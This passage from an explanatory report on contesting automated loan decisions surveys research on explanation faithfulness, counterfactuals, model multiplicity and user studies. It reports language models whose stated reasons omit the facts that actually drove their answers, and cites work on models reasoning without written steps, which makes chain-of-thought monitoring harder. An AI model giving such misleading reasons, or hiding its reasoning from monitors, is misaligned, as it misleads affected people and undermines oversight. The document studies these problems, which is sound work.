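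To turn this into a score, a second language model lists the facts in a question and rewrites the question with one fact changed or removed. The researchers run the original and each altered version 50 times. They then compare two numbers for each fact *c*:

> CE(c) = average distance between the model's answers before and after *c* changes
>
> EE(c) = share of the model's reasons that cite *c*

The score is the correlation between CE and EE across the facts in a question. It is close to 1 if the reasons mostly cite the facts that affected the answer, and below 0 if they mostly cite facts that did not. Matton and colleagues applied the method to 30 questions designed to bring out social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams.

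| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

With so few questions, the scores are too imprecise to show which model is most faithful. The range for GPT-4o on the bias questions, for example, is 0.24 to 0.86.

One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asks which is generally incompetent. GPT-4o nearly always answered that this was undetermined. Its reasons always cited what the men were doing, which had an effect of only 0.03, and never their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. When the researchers removed the men's wealth from the question, GPT-4o often picked the man who was asking for help. Mentioning wealth therefore made GPT-4o less likely to choose either man, probably because OpenAI had trained it to avoid judgments about social groups,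 so the cause its reasons omitted need not have been a prejudice.

In one medical question, the patient's mental state on arrival affected Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer more than any other fact, but its explanations never mentioned it. They nearly always cited the vital signs, which had much less effect. A doctor who relied on those explanations to check the answer would have reviewed the vital signs instead of the patient's mental state.

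### Predicting other decisions from the reasons

Mayne and colleagues make a better case for self-written reasons. They argue that a faithful reason should help someone predict how the model will decide similar cases. They took 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets on subjects such as income, staff leaving their jobs, bank marketing and disease. A second model saw the first model's answer to one case and predicted its answer to the other, once without the reason and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the reason delivered:

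> ( accuracy with the reason − accuracy without it ) / ( 1 − accuracy without it )

If predictions were right 80 per cent of the time without the reason and 86 per cent with it, the score would be 30 per cent, because accuracy rose by 6 of a possible 20 points. Reasons improved predictions for all 18 models tested, with scores from 11 to 37 per cent.

Part of this benefit could come from any sensible explanation of the same answer. To test this, the researchers replaced each model's reason with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. Scores fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 points from a starting level of 30 to 36 per cent. A model's own reason therefore seems to contain a little information that an unrelated model could not supply, but that model's explanation provides most of the same predictive value.

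Between 5 and 15 per cent of the reasons were so misleading that all five predicting models got the second case wrong. In one of these, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to stay on course, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. A lender with similar average scores could still send some applicants misleading reasons, and the wording would not show which reasons were misleading.

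### Training models to report what they weigh

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment in which they could measure the right answer. They invented 100 decision makers, each choosing between two options of one kind, such as flats, loans or holidays, that differed on five attributes. They assigned each decision maker a random weight between −100 and 100 for every attribute. They then trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it on 50 choices by each decision maker, without including the weights.

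The researchers then estimated the weights the models used from a new set of choices, and asked the models in separate conversations to state those weights. The correlation between stated and estimated weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. For versions without the training, it was 0.10 and −0.01, so common-sense guesses about the weights could not explain the result.

Next, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the decision makers and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Squaring GPT-4o's correlations shows that its reports accounted for about 29 per cent of the variation in the actual weights before this training and 55 per cent after it. For choices that the researchers had not trained the models to make, the correlations also rose, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70.

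The test was easier than writing a refusal letter in one respect: the researchers asked about all five attributes by name, so the models could not leave one out, as happened in the hiring study. A lender could likewise ask for a weight on every item in the file. In version C the model would then have to give a figure for job length, though it might be wrong. Plunkett and colleagues did not establish whether the models inspected their own processing or had learned to report accurately when they learned the preferences.

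Other researchers train models to match internal measurements. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) taught models to describe their own activations and the influence of particular input words. The correct answers came from existing interpretability tools, so the explanations can only be as reliable as those tools. A model usually learned to explain itself better than another model learned to explain it, even when the other model was more capable.

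*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a model when its reasoning text carries information about its output. This training made the text more relevant to the final answer, even in models whose reasoning nobody had deliberately degraded.

Models' growing ability to reason without writing anything down may work against such training. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, tests behind UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without any written working, mathematics problems that take a strong student about 40 minutes. The figure for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that models became better at unwritten reasoning as their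 basic ability to predict text improved. Deciding a loan from four facts is far easier than a 40-minute mathematics problem, so a current model could easily reach the verdict in version C without using the reason it writes.

### Changing a fact and running the model again

A lender can test the reason given for a particular refusal with a simplified form of Matton and colleagues' method. The lender reruns the case twice, once with a fact that the reason cites changed and once with a fact that it doesn't cite changed. If the reason is faithful, only the first change should affect the verdict.

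Language models can give different answers to the same input, so the lender has to run each version many times. Suppose it runs the original file in version C 50 times and the model refuses 45 times, or 90 per cent. It then changes one fact at a time:

| Change to the file | Refusals after the change | Fall | Original reasons citing the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments from 2 to 0 | 84% | 6 points | 94% |
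| Card use from 90% to 40% | 40% | 50 points | 90% |
| Months in job from 7 to 24 | 20% | 70 points | 4% |
| Monthly income from 2,400 to 3,400 | 88% | 2 points | 10% |

The reasons cite card use, which matters, and rarely cite income, which hardly matters. But they almost never cite job length, which matters most, and they nearly always cite missed payments, for which a fall of 6 points could easily be chance with only 50 runs. The correlation between the last two columns is about −0.2.

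In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) call a reason *incomplete* if it omits a fact that influenced the answer and *unsound* if it cites one that did not. The reason in version C's letter is both, because it omits job length, which influenced the answer, and cites two missed payments, which did not. An applicant who trusted the letter would worry about the missed payments and not ask about job length.

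The check also works on a rule reference. If the model cites clause 4.2 and still refuses the applicant when the file shows 24 months, something other than the clause was enough for a refusal.

Luo and colleagues also used the check to repair mismatches. Their software removes every fact that the reason did not cite, reruns the model on the rest and keeps the new answer. In version C it would delete job length and income, so the wrong 7 could no longer affect the verdict. On questions with planted hints, the correlation between influence and citation rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for one model and from 0.34 to 0.92 for another. On social bias questions the gains were much smaller and could have been due to chance.

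The repair does not fix unsound reasons, and it would also delete a good income that ought to count in an applicant's favour. It works poorly if the model cites different facts each time, because the reasons from the rerun may omit other influential facts. One small model had this problem, and the repair did not reduce the number of influential facts missing from its reasons.

Changing one fact at a time can miss causes that overlap, as in the earlier example of a model that gave the same risk for high card use, missed payments or both. When a file has both, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither appears to have mattered. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) notes that tests of whether each cited factor was necessary will fail in this way whenever several factors are each sufficient. The lender can find the overlap by changing both facts together, but a file with 20 facts has 190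 pairs, which would take 9,500 runs at 50 runs each.

Facts in a file also depend on one another. If the lender changes the job length to 24 months but leaves the start date at October 2025, the file contradicts itself, and the contradiction may affect the model's verdict. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes fails on facts linked like this.

The check covers only the facts someone thinks to change. The lender in version C might test every financial figure but never try a different name, and changing names is how Karvonen and Marks found the effects of race and sex. The reruns must also use the same model version, instructions and order of reason and verdict as the original decision, since changing any of these can change the result.

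A thorough check would show that job length had a large effect and that the letter left it out, but it would not show that the 7 is wrong. The lender could then add the recorded figure to the letter, where the applicant could see it.

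## Which errors each form lets a person find and contest

An applicant might also want to contest errors other than a wrong job length. In their recommendations for government systems, Landau and colleagues list possible errors such as biased training data, a program that does not follow the law, and staff misreading the system's recommendation. A system that works with probabilities will also get some cases wrong even when everyone has done their job properly.

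### Six kinds of error

The form of the reasons also affects whether a person can detect an outdated rule. Suppose, as before, that the lender has cut the minimum in clause 4.2 to 6 months but its engine still applies the old 12. The clause number is the same in both versions, so a bare reference would not reveal the mistake. A reference that quoted the 12 months would reveal it to anyone who could look up the current policy. With a structured object, an adviser could compare the policy version it records with the date of the decision.

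A program can also misapply the right rule to the right facts. With the reversed comparison sign described earlier, the engine would refuse people with 19 months on file. An applicant who read about the 12-month minimum would have grounds to object, but would not know whether the error was in the file or the program. A structured object would show that it was in the program by listing the 19 months, the minimum of 12 and the refusal together.

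A faulty model is harder to spot. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, imagine one that favours people with two to four years in their job over people with five or more. A borrower with 15 years in the same job might be suspicious of a letter that gave "length of employment" as a reason, but the letter could not show whether the model had found a real pattern or an accident in its data.

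A payload cannot list evidence the lender never had. But if the applicant missed both payments while in hospital, a full list of the recorded facts would at least show them that the hospital stay was missing.

A lender that used race would be unlikely to list it as a reason code. The model is more likely to rely on a stand-in such as a postcode, which looks harmless in all three forms.

| Error | Ranked factors | Rule reference | Structured object |
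|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | May name the feature, but not its value | Reveals it if the true fact meets the stated threshold | Recorded value and its source |
| Wrong rule or version | Nothing | Reveals it only with the wording or version | Version and date, to compare with the policy in force |
| Rule misapplied | Nothing | Grounds for suspicion | Fact, condition and result together |
| Faulty model | Sometimes an odd factor | Nothing | Model version and inputs, for someone else to test |
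| Relevant evidence left out | Nothing | A clue if the rule mentions an exception | Its absence from the list of facts |
| Unlawful factor | Only if it ranks high under its own name | Only if the rule itself uses it | Direct use, but not stand-ins |

The last column assumes that the lender fills in every field honestly. Even then, the object gives little direct evidence of a faulty model or of an input that stands in for race. Someone usually has to run the system again with different inputs to find those errors.

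### Working out a counterfactual statement

A counterfactual statement describes what the system would have decided if some inputs had been different and the rest had stayed the same. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a lender that refused a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 but would have approved it at £45,000. They argue that such statements help people contest decisions, because someone who does not know which data mattered may have to check tens of thousands of records for a mistake.

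Their example gives both the recorded income, £30,000, and the income needed, £45,000, which makes it much more useful for finding errors. If the borrower really earns £40,000, a letter giving only the £45,000 would seem fair, but the borrower could spot the mistake if it also gave the £30,000.

Many counterfactual statements are true of any one refusal, so the software usually looks for the smallest change. To compare months with percentages, it needs a common scale. According to Barocas and colleagues, most researchers divide each change by the feature's *median absolute deviation* (MAD), which is the median distance from the middle value in the lender's data:

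> distance = Σ |new value − old value| / MAD of that feature

In version A, the score would have risen from 60 to 70 if the applicant had either used 79 per cent of the card limit instead of 90, or been in the job for 12 months instead of 7. Suppose the MAD is 22 percentage points for card use and 20 months for job length.

- Card use: 11 / 22 = 0.5
- Job length: 5 / 20 = 0.25

Job length needs the smaller change, so the letter would read, "You would have been approved with 12 months in your current job instead of the 7 on file." The applicant would see the mistake. If job length varied less among the lender's customers, with a MAD of 5 months, the distance for job length would be 1. The letter would then mention card use instead, and the applicant would not learn that the file said 7 months. Whether they found the mistake would depend on how long other people had been in their jobs.

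### Four hidden assumptions

Barocas and colleagues find four assumptions behind both counterfactual statements and ranked factors. One is that a lender's data can supply a scale for comparing changes in different factors. An extra year in a job might equal $5,000 of income on one lender's scale and $10,000 on another's. Neither figure reflects how hard the change would be for a particular person.

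The second assumption is that a change in a feature matches something people can do. An applicant who needs a higher income might take a better-paid job, which would reset their months in the job to zero and could lead to another refusal. If they waited for a pay rise instead, their income and months in the job would both increase, so they might need a smaller rise than the letter suggested.

Third, the advice assumes that the loan is the only thing at stake. Someone planning to change jobs for better health insurance could lose a lot by keeping their current job to qualify for credit.

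The fourth assumption is that the model stays the same while the applicant makes the change, responds in one direction as a feature rises, and gives only yes-or-no answers. In practice, lenders retrain their models and set interest rates. A lender could truthfully name the change that would qualify an applicant for a high-interest loan without mentioning what would qualify them for a cheaper one.

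Most of these problems affect recourse more than contestation. A person who contests a past refusal doesn't need the change to be practical, and only the model that refused them matters. But in both cases the lender chooses which true statement to send. Barocas and colleagues think the law should at least make lenders disclose how they generate their explanations. They also suggest exploring a legal duty to act in the applicant's interest, like the one lawyers owe their clients.

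### Letting people ask their own questions

Huang and Grote would let the applicant make some of this choice by asking the model a limited number of "what if" questions. They consider three kinds of complaint.

The first is discrimination. Suppose a rejected job applicant would have been hired with one more year of experience, and would also have been hired if they were white. Software that looks for the smallest change might report only the missing year of experience. Huang and Grote argue that the applicant should be able to rely on the fact that they would have been hired if they were white, even if race was not the main reason for the rejection. They also warn that testing one attribute at a time can miss discrimination, because a model might still reject the applicant if only their race or only their sex were different, but accept them if both were. With five yes-or-no attributes, there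 are 31 combinations to test.

*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) draws on philosophical and social-scientific work about what social categories are to argue that we may not be able to change a person's race while holding the rest of their life fixed. This objection is serious for claims about what would have happened to a person of another race. It is weaker against the narrower claim that the program gives a different answer when someone edits the race field, since anyone with access can check that. But a program that gives the same answer after the edit may still discriminate through postcodes.

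The second kind of complaint is that a generally accurate model is wrong about one person. Huang and Grote imagine software that predicts chronic fatigue for a vegan because vegan diets often contain little iron. This patient has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. Learning that the prediction depended on diet would help the patient challenge it only if they knew enough medicine to see why the usual pattern didn't apply.

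The third kind is a mistake in the data or the arithmetic. In Huang and Grote's example, a bank refuses a mortgage because it recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual statement about that ratio would expose the error, but nobody can know in advance to send that statement. They think the bank could much more easily show people their records and ask whether the records are accurate.

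The invented case supports them. If the applicant in version A had only the ranked letter and could ask three questions, they would probably ask about card balances, missed payments and income, all of which the lender had recorded correctly. If the lender showed them the recorded facts first, they would need to ask only what the score would have been with 19 months.

The number of questions has to be limited because someone who asked enough of them could reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. The applicant therefore has to decide whether to focus on the most likely errors or ask about different kinds. Huang and Grote see the most need here for a caseworker who knows the model and has seen earlier disputes.

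### Why an error near the case may not be an error in the case

Huang and Grote ask what would justify reviewing a decision. Freiesleben and colleagues ask what would justify overturning it, and conclude that common explanation methods are not enough. They distinguish four levels of contestability, listed here from strongest to weakest.

| Level | What a refused applicant can show | Evidence that supports it |
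|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | They would have repaid | Overruling evidence |
| Epistemic contestability | Their true features justified approval at the lender's own threshold | Incorrect facts, or disagreement among equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly about someone similar | A counterfactual statement or an anchor that conflicts with a correct intuition |
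| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's probability is wrong for someone similar | A LIME result that conflicts with a correct intuition |

An explanation only describes the model. To find an error, the applicant has to compare the explanation with an intuition about how the model should behave.

With a counterfactual statement, the intuition is that very similar people should get the same decision. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on old German credit data and found an applicant whom it refused a loan of 1,344 marks but would have approved for 1,382. If the correct decision is the same for both amounts, the tree must be wrong about one of them. But the mistake could be the approval at 1,382, in which case the refusal was right. (They chose the most striking case among all the refusals, and the tree was poor. It was right about 68 per cent of people in a dataset where 70 per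 cent were good risks.)

They prove the general point with a model that has one feature, *x*, between 0 and 1. The true probability of repayment is equal to *x*, and the lender approves anyone above 0.5. The model's estimate is 2*x* up to the midpoint and 2 − 2*x* after it, so it rises and then falls. These four people are based on their counterexamples, with one value moved slightly off the threshold:

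| *x* | True probability | Model's estimate | Correct decision | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 20% | 40% | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 26% | 52% | Refuse | Approve |
| 0.49 | 49% | 98% | Refuse | Approve |
| 0.60 | 60% | 80% | Approve | Approve |

The person at 0.20 could point out that the model approves someone almost identical at 0.26. This shows that the model is wrong to approve the person at 0.26.

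LIME, which fits a straight line to the model's behaviour near one person, supports an even weaker conclusion. At 0.60 the line slopes down, although a higher *x* should mean a better chance of repayment, so the model's probabilities are wrong in this area. Yet every decision between 0.5 and 0.7 is correct, because the true and estimated probabilities are both above the threshold. The proof also requires the line's average squared error to be smaller than the variance produced by the slope on that feature, since otherwise the slope could be an accident of the fit.

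An anchor, a rule that nearly guarantees the model's result, can conflict with a person's own rule about what should be enough for a decision. Suppose an anchor for refusal has a precision of 97 per cent, so the model approves 3 per cent of the people who fit it. The applicant has a correct rule that everyone who meets certain conditions should be approved. If more than 3 per cent of the nearby cases fit both rules, the model must be refusing some people it should approve.

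Freiesleben and colleagues seem to underestimate the applicant's evidence. If the rule has no exceptions and the refused applicant satisfies it, then the refusal is wrong. Their counterexample avoids this because the rule covers only people below 0.5 and the person in it is at 0.55. Still, the applicant would win on the rule and the refusal alone, so the anchor would add nothing. Most lending rules also have exceptions. A high salary, for instance, may not be enough if someone has large debts.

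The two papers conflict less than they seem to. If asking to borrow 38 marks more turns a refusal into an approval, that is a good reason for a person to review the file, though it doesn't establish what they will find.

### Disagreement among equally good models

The first kind of evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues consider strong enough for a reversal is *predictive multiplicity*. A lender makes some arbitrary choices when it trains a model, such as the random seed. Different choices would have produced other models with about the same accuracy, and these may disagree about individual applicants. Freiesleben and colleagues count models as equally good only if they come from the same selection process and data, so that they fit both the lender's background knowledge and its records.

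Suppose a lender trains ten such models, of which three approve an applicant and seven refuse.

- If the correct decision is to approve, seven of the ten models are wrong.
- If the correct decision is to refuse, three are wrong.

Nobody needs to know which decision is correct to see that at least three of the ten are wrong. The estimated lower bound on the chance of error is therefore 0.3. In general,

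> chance of error ≥ the smaller of (share of models that approve, share that refuse)

The bound is high when some models' predictions are just above the threshold and the others are just below it, or when the predictions are far apart, with one model predicting a 5 per cent risk of default and another 60 per cent. The second situation is probably more useful to an applicant, because a lender can respond to the first by saying that any threshold will produce close calls.

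The theorem assumes that the lender's model is a random draw from the possible models, that the lender has no good reason to prefer it, and that the facts on file are correct. The last assumption is false in the invented case. If all ten models received the figure of 7 months, all ten might refuse, and the bound would be 0 even though the refusal was wrong.

Ten models are also a small sample. If three out of ten approve, the share among all possible models could plausibly be from 7 to 65 per cent. Small samples also tend to underestimate the bound. If the models were evenly split, the true bound would be 0.5, but two randomly chosen models would agree half the time, giving an estimate of 0, and disagree half the time, giving 0.5. The average estimate would be 0.25.

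A more basic objection is that the 0.3 is the chance that a randomly drawn model, including one that would have approved the applicant, decides this case wrongly, rather than the chance that this particular refusal is wrong. If the correct decision was to refuse, the three mistaken models are the ones that approved the applicant, who then has nothing to overturn. Concluding that the refusal has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong requires assuming that each model's decision is equally likely to be correct for this applicant, which good overall accuracy doesn't guarantee.

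Even if the chance of error were really 30 per cent, the refusal would still be more likely right than wrong. A chance that size seems to justify a careful review, but not automatic approval. A lender that approved everyone with three votes out of ten would in effect adopt a more lenient policy.

Lenders could also make the number look better by using nearly identical models. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want the set drawn at random from all plausible, high-performing models, without considering the applicant's features. Training these models costs money, and each would have to meet the lender's fairness standards.

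The same arithmetic applies when a language model gives different answers for the same file. In version C, the model refused the original file in 45 of 50 runs, so at least 10 per cent of the runs gave the wrong answer, whichever answer is correct.

### Incorrect facts

The second kind of evidence, a wrong fact whose correction reverses the result, is more decisive. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a refusal is epistemically wrong if correcting such a fact would reverse it. Their theorem assumes that the model makes correct decisions, although the proof needs this only for the applicant's true features.

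The applicant needs to know the recorded facts and to have *what-if access*, which means being able to see the model's output for a limited set of inputs that they choose. In the invented case, correcting 7 months to 19 would have these effects:

| System | With 7 months | With 19 months | Does the correction secure the loan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A, scorecard | 60, pass mark 65 | 70 | Yes |
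| Version B, rule engine | Refused under clause 4.2 | Meets every condition | Yes |
| Stricter lender, scorecard | 75, pass mark 145 | At most 95 | No |
| Version C, language model | Refused in 90% of runs | Not yet run (refused in 20% of runs with 24 months) | Probably |

At the stricter lender, the applicant is still entitled to a correct file, but this error did not cause the refusal. In version C the lender would again need many runs, and it should decide in advance how to treat a split result.

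### Overruling evidence

The third kind of evidence, overruling evidence, is a relevant fact that the system never considered. The data on file may be correct and the model may be using it well, but something else about the person would change the decision. A student accused of cheating might produce dated drafts of the essay. Overruling evidence is usually as close as a loan applicant can get to normative contestability, because nobody can observe in advance whether they will repay. Sometimes no such evidence exists, as in Freiesleben and colleagues' example of a borrower who looks certain to default but later wins the lottery.

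They support this kind of challenge with a theorem that decisions based on more evidence contain no more mistakes on average, provided the probabilities are the best possible ones for the evidence used. As written, the proof works only if the lender's threshold is 50 per cent. Suppose a lender approves people whose chance of repayment is above 90 per cent, and 92 of 100 similar applicants would repay. The lender approves all 100 and makes 8 mistakes by lending to people who won't repay. A new fact then divides the applicants into two groups of 50. All 50 people in the first group would repay, and 42 in the second would. The second group's chance of repayment is 84 per cent, so the lender refuses everyone in it and makes 42 mistakes by turning away people who would have repaid.

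The lender is still better off. A 90 per cent threshold implies that it considers a default nine times as costly as refusing a good borrower, so its losses fall from 72 units to 42. More evidence therefore helps the decision maker by its own standard, but doesn't necessarily reduce the number of people wrongly refused.

It can also be hard to use. The lender's model has no input for a stay in hospital, so the applicant has to persuade a person that the stay matters. At the stricter lender, even full marks for both missed payments and job length would raise the score only to 135, so the applicant would need a reviewer who could consider more than the scorecard.

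Freiesleben and colleagues leave out objections to the lender's goals, its threshold or its use of protected attributes. They treat the lender's goals as given in all three of their kinds of evidence, so an applicant who thinks the 12-month rule is unfair would find little help there.

### What a reviewer needs besides the payload

Wachter and colleagues describe four ways to handle a challenge. A person could decide the case again without the system, or decide it while taking the system's output into account. A person could also check the inputs and let the system decide again, or the system could rerun the case with nobody involved. Any of these would fix version B once the lender had corrected the file, but only the first two would let a person consider the hospital stay.

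The reviewer needs the evidence itself as well as the summary in the payload. A structured object can show that the payroll file gave a start date of October 2025, but the reviewer needs the employment contract to know that the date is wrong. Landau and colleagues add that software should not narrow what counts as evidence. If the legal test is whether a treatment is medically necessary, a patient must be able to show that it is with facts the program did not consider.

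The reviewer also needs authority to change the result. Landau and colleagues describe a loan officer who may lend only to people with credit scores above 580. The officer refuses an applicant with a score of 580, but the software effectively makes the decision. A reviewer bound by the same rule could only correct the score's inputs.

Kerry Thornhill separates these powers in *Making agentic banking decisions contestable*, Contestability's response to Hong Kong's banking regulator. A fictional customer earns a monthly salary of HKD 24,000 and another HKD 6,000 under a services contract, and applies for a loan that requires an income of HKD 30,000. In one version, the bank's AI agent mistakes the contract payments for transfers between the customer's own accounts. The refusal notice names the excluded payments, so the customer can explain what they are. A reviewer reads the bank statements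 and the contract and withdraws that ground for refusal, though the bank still has to decide on the loan.

In the other version, the agent makes no mistake. The bank's rule excludes contracts that either side can end with less than 90 days' notice, and the customer's contract requires only 30. The customer asks why a short notice period should make the whole HKD 6,000 count as zero. The reviewer has the rule but no record of the reason for it, so he asks the department responsible rather than inventing one. The refusal stays in force and the objection remains open.

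Rechecking the sum or explaining how the model works would not answer that customer's objection. Thornhill recommends that the case record state separately whether the bank has answered the objection, whether the original ground still stands, and what the final decision is. The record should also list the evidence the reviewer considered and who had authority to act on it. Without such a record, the customer could not tell whether the reviewer had weighed the contract or only confirmed the score. Nobody has yet tested the procedure with real customers.

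Landau and colleagues advise agencies to monitor how many people contest decisions and why, because a high rate may point to a flaw in the system.

### Contesting a decision by argument

What-if questions let people change the facts but do not let them dispute how a fact counts. Some researchers propose representing a decision as a set of arguments that people can add to or attack. An early example is Algocate, which Henin and Le Métayer proposed in 2021. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, it is an interactive tool that produces evidence for and against a decision by referring to norms and justifications. They consider the idea sound but hard to put into practice, because someone has to write down all the norms in logical form and rank the arguments by strength.

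*Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) describes how a challenge would work in a system of this type. The software holds a graph of arguments whose links show which ones attack others. When a user adds an argument or changes an argument's strength, a program called a solver recalculates which arguments stand across the whole graph.

For the invented loan, one argument for refusal might be that the applicant is new in the job. The applicant could attack it by arguing that only the employer's name was new. If the solver accepted this, the result would depend on the strength of the remaining arguments for refusal. The applicant could add the hospital stay to the graph in the same way, as an attack on the inference from missed payments to unreliability. Neither a ranked letter nor a corrected scorecard has a place for that objection.

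*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) extends the idea from one case to many. Its system, ArgEval, builds general graphs of each option's benefits and drawbacks and applies them to individual cases, so correcting a general graph can also change later decisions. If the lender's graph treated every new employer name as a new job, one successful challenge could fix the mistake for everyone affected. ArgEval was highly competitive at recommending treatments for glioblastoma, a brain cancer, but its developers left user tests for later work.

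*Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes using argumentation before anyone makes a decision. The software would set out competing hypotheses with the evidence for and against each, instead of recommending one. A loan officer would see the cases for approval and refusal together, and might notice that the case for refusal depended heavily on a single date. This is a position paper, so it has no results on whether officers would notice.

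How much these systems help a person contest a decision depends on whether the graph produces it. If the solver's output is the decision, defeating an argument can change the result. If a learned model has already refused the loan and other software builds a graph to support the refusal, the applicant could defeat every argument in the graph without affecting the model. Someone also has to set the strength of each argument. A lender that gave "missed payments" enough weight could accept the applicant's argument about the job and still refuse the loan. The dispute would then be about why missed payments should count for so much.

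## What experiments show about people who read these explanations

Experiments on explanations may measure any of four outcomes: whether readers like the explanation or think the decision fairer because of it, whether they understand the system better, whether they make better decisions with the explanation than without it, and whether they get a wrong decision overturned. Success on one outcome doesn't imply success on the others. For example, the applicant in version A could find the three-line letter clear and courteous, learn from it that card balances matter to the lender, and never ask what the file says about their job.

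Much of the evidence comes from paid online participants who read about an invented person's application. This limits what it can show about errors in the file, because participants can't recognise a wrong number from memory as a real applicant could.

### Whether the decision seems fair

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, wrote fictional cases in which software refused someone a loan, a promotion or the cheapest car insurance, froze their bank account, or moved them off an overbooked flight. They explained the outcomes in four styles:

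- a list of inputs with the weight of each, much like ranked factors with numbers
- the change in each input that would have altered the result, which is a counterfactual statement
- the most similar past customer and what happened to them
- statistics on people of the same age, sex, income or occupation

In one online study, 325 people in five groups each read 12 cases, with either the same style of explanation throughout or none. They rated how far they agreed that, for example, the process was fair and the person in the case deserved the outcome. The style of explanation made little difference, except to ratings of the process in the loan cases and ratings of whether the software had considered appropriate factors.

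In a second study, 65 people read about applicants whom four lenders or insurers had turned down, each giving its reasons in a different style. This time, style had clear effects. The comparison with a similar customer was rated worst, and consistently worse than the counterfactual statement on fairness of process and choice of factors. Binns and colleagues suggest that people who keep seeing one style get used to it and attend to the facts of the case instead. Most refused applicants see only one letter, so the first study probably applies better to them, though someone who applies to several lenders could see several styles, as the second group did.

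Some of the 19 people interviewed raised objections that a better format would not remove. One agreed that existing debts were relevant but thought a weight of minus 7 was disproportionate. Another pointed out that a past customer who failed to repay might have fallen terminally ill. Several objected to judging anyone by what similar people had done. One explanation, from Kolarova and Schmude, is that people see decision software as a puppet of the institution behind it, so they also want to know why the institution would want this result.

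In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) asked 267 people about Kim, whose bank had refused a loan. They varied four things independently: whether the bank explained the refusal, whether an employee oversaw the software's low-confidence cases, whether and how Kim could contest the result, and whether the money was for a house or a holiday.

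Explanations raised ratings of the information Kim received, especially among people who knew little about AI. The right to contest the decision raised ratings of the process, while human oversight had no detectable effect on them. The purpose of the loan did not change any of the effects tested. Both ratings predicted how fair people found the decision overall, but each point on the process rating predicted about three times as large a difference in overall fairness as each point on the information rating.

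The study included two kinds of appeal. In one, Kim could object and send new information, and the same system would reassess the application. In the other, a different person would decide again using the information Kim had already provided. Participants rated the two about equally fair. For the applicant in the invented case, the two would be very different, because the first would allow the applicant to send an employment contract, while in the second the new reviewer might just see the same 7.

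Having an explanation also made no detectable difference to how much the right to contest improved the ratings. An appeal seemed to make the process fairer even when Kim had no explanation to base it on. Participants still rated Kim's ability to express views low. On a scale from −3 to 3, the rating was −1.84 with no appeal and −0.81 with the chance to object and add information. Yurrita and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Vaccaro and colleagues in which none of the appeal designs made a decision seem fairer, so the benefit may depend on the setting.

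### Whether readers understand the system

Having people predict a system's output is a better test of whether they understand it than asking them, since their own reports are a poor measure. In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) gave 127 people an invented app that judges whether a driver is over the legal alcohol limit. The app uses five features: units drunk, body weight, length of the drinking session, sex, and whether the stomach is full.

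Each participant predicted the app's answer for 40 drivers and saw the correct answer after each one. A counterfactual group also read what would have changed the answer, for example that a driver called John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 4. A causal group read the reason for the answer, for example that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units. The control group read only the answer. All three groups then judged 40 more drivers without feedback or explanations.

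| | Counterfactual | Causal | Result only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, both rounds | 63.6% | 61.4% | 59.0% |
| Satisfaction score | 27.8 | 22.8 | 25.9 |
| Trust score | 26.2 | 20.2 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group predicted more accurately than the control group, but by less than 5 percentage points. Someone guessing between "over" and "under" would be right half the time. The causal group's accuracy did not differ reliably from either of the other groups'. Yet the counterfactual group was much more satisfied and trusting than the causal group. From the ratings alone, the researchers might have concluded that counterfactual explanations taught people far more than causal ones.

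The causal sentence is like a ranked factor with the recorded value added. It did not help people much in this experiment because it gave them no threshold. But an applicant who read "refused because you have been in your job for 7 months" could see that the figure was wrong without knowing the threshold. A test of how well people learn a system's behaviour can therefore understate the value of an explanation that would help them find an error in their own file.

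Practice improved predictions when the question concerned sex or a full stomach, but not when it concerned weight, units or time. Warren and colleagues think people may find it easier to understand that a credit score must go from "bad" to "good" than from 3.4 to 4.6. Using categories might be good advice for recourse but could do harm in contestation, because "short time in job", though simpler than "7 months", omits the figure the applicant needs.

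A feeling of understanding can also be mistaken. In an earlier experiment that Warren and colleagues summarise, people used a simulated app that recommended insulin doses. Those who saw rule-based explanations were better at identifying the feature that had decided a recommendation, and felt they understood the app better. But they were no better at predicting its advice, and they tended to follow it even when it was wrong.

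User tests of any kind are fairly rare in this field. Warren and colleagues cite a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations, only 21 per cent of which included one.

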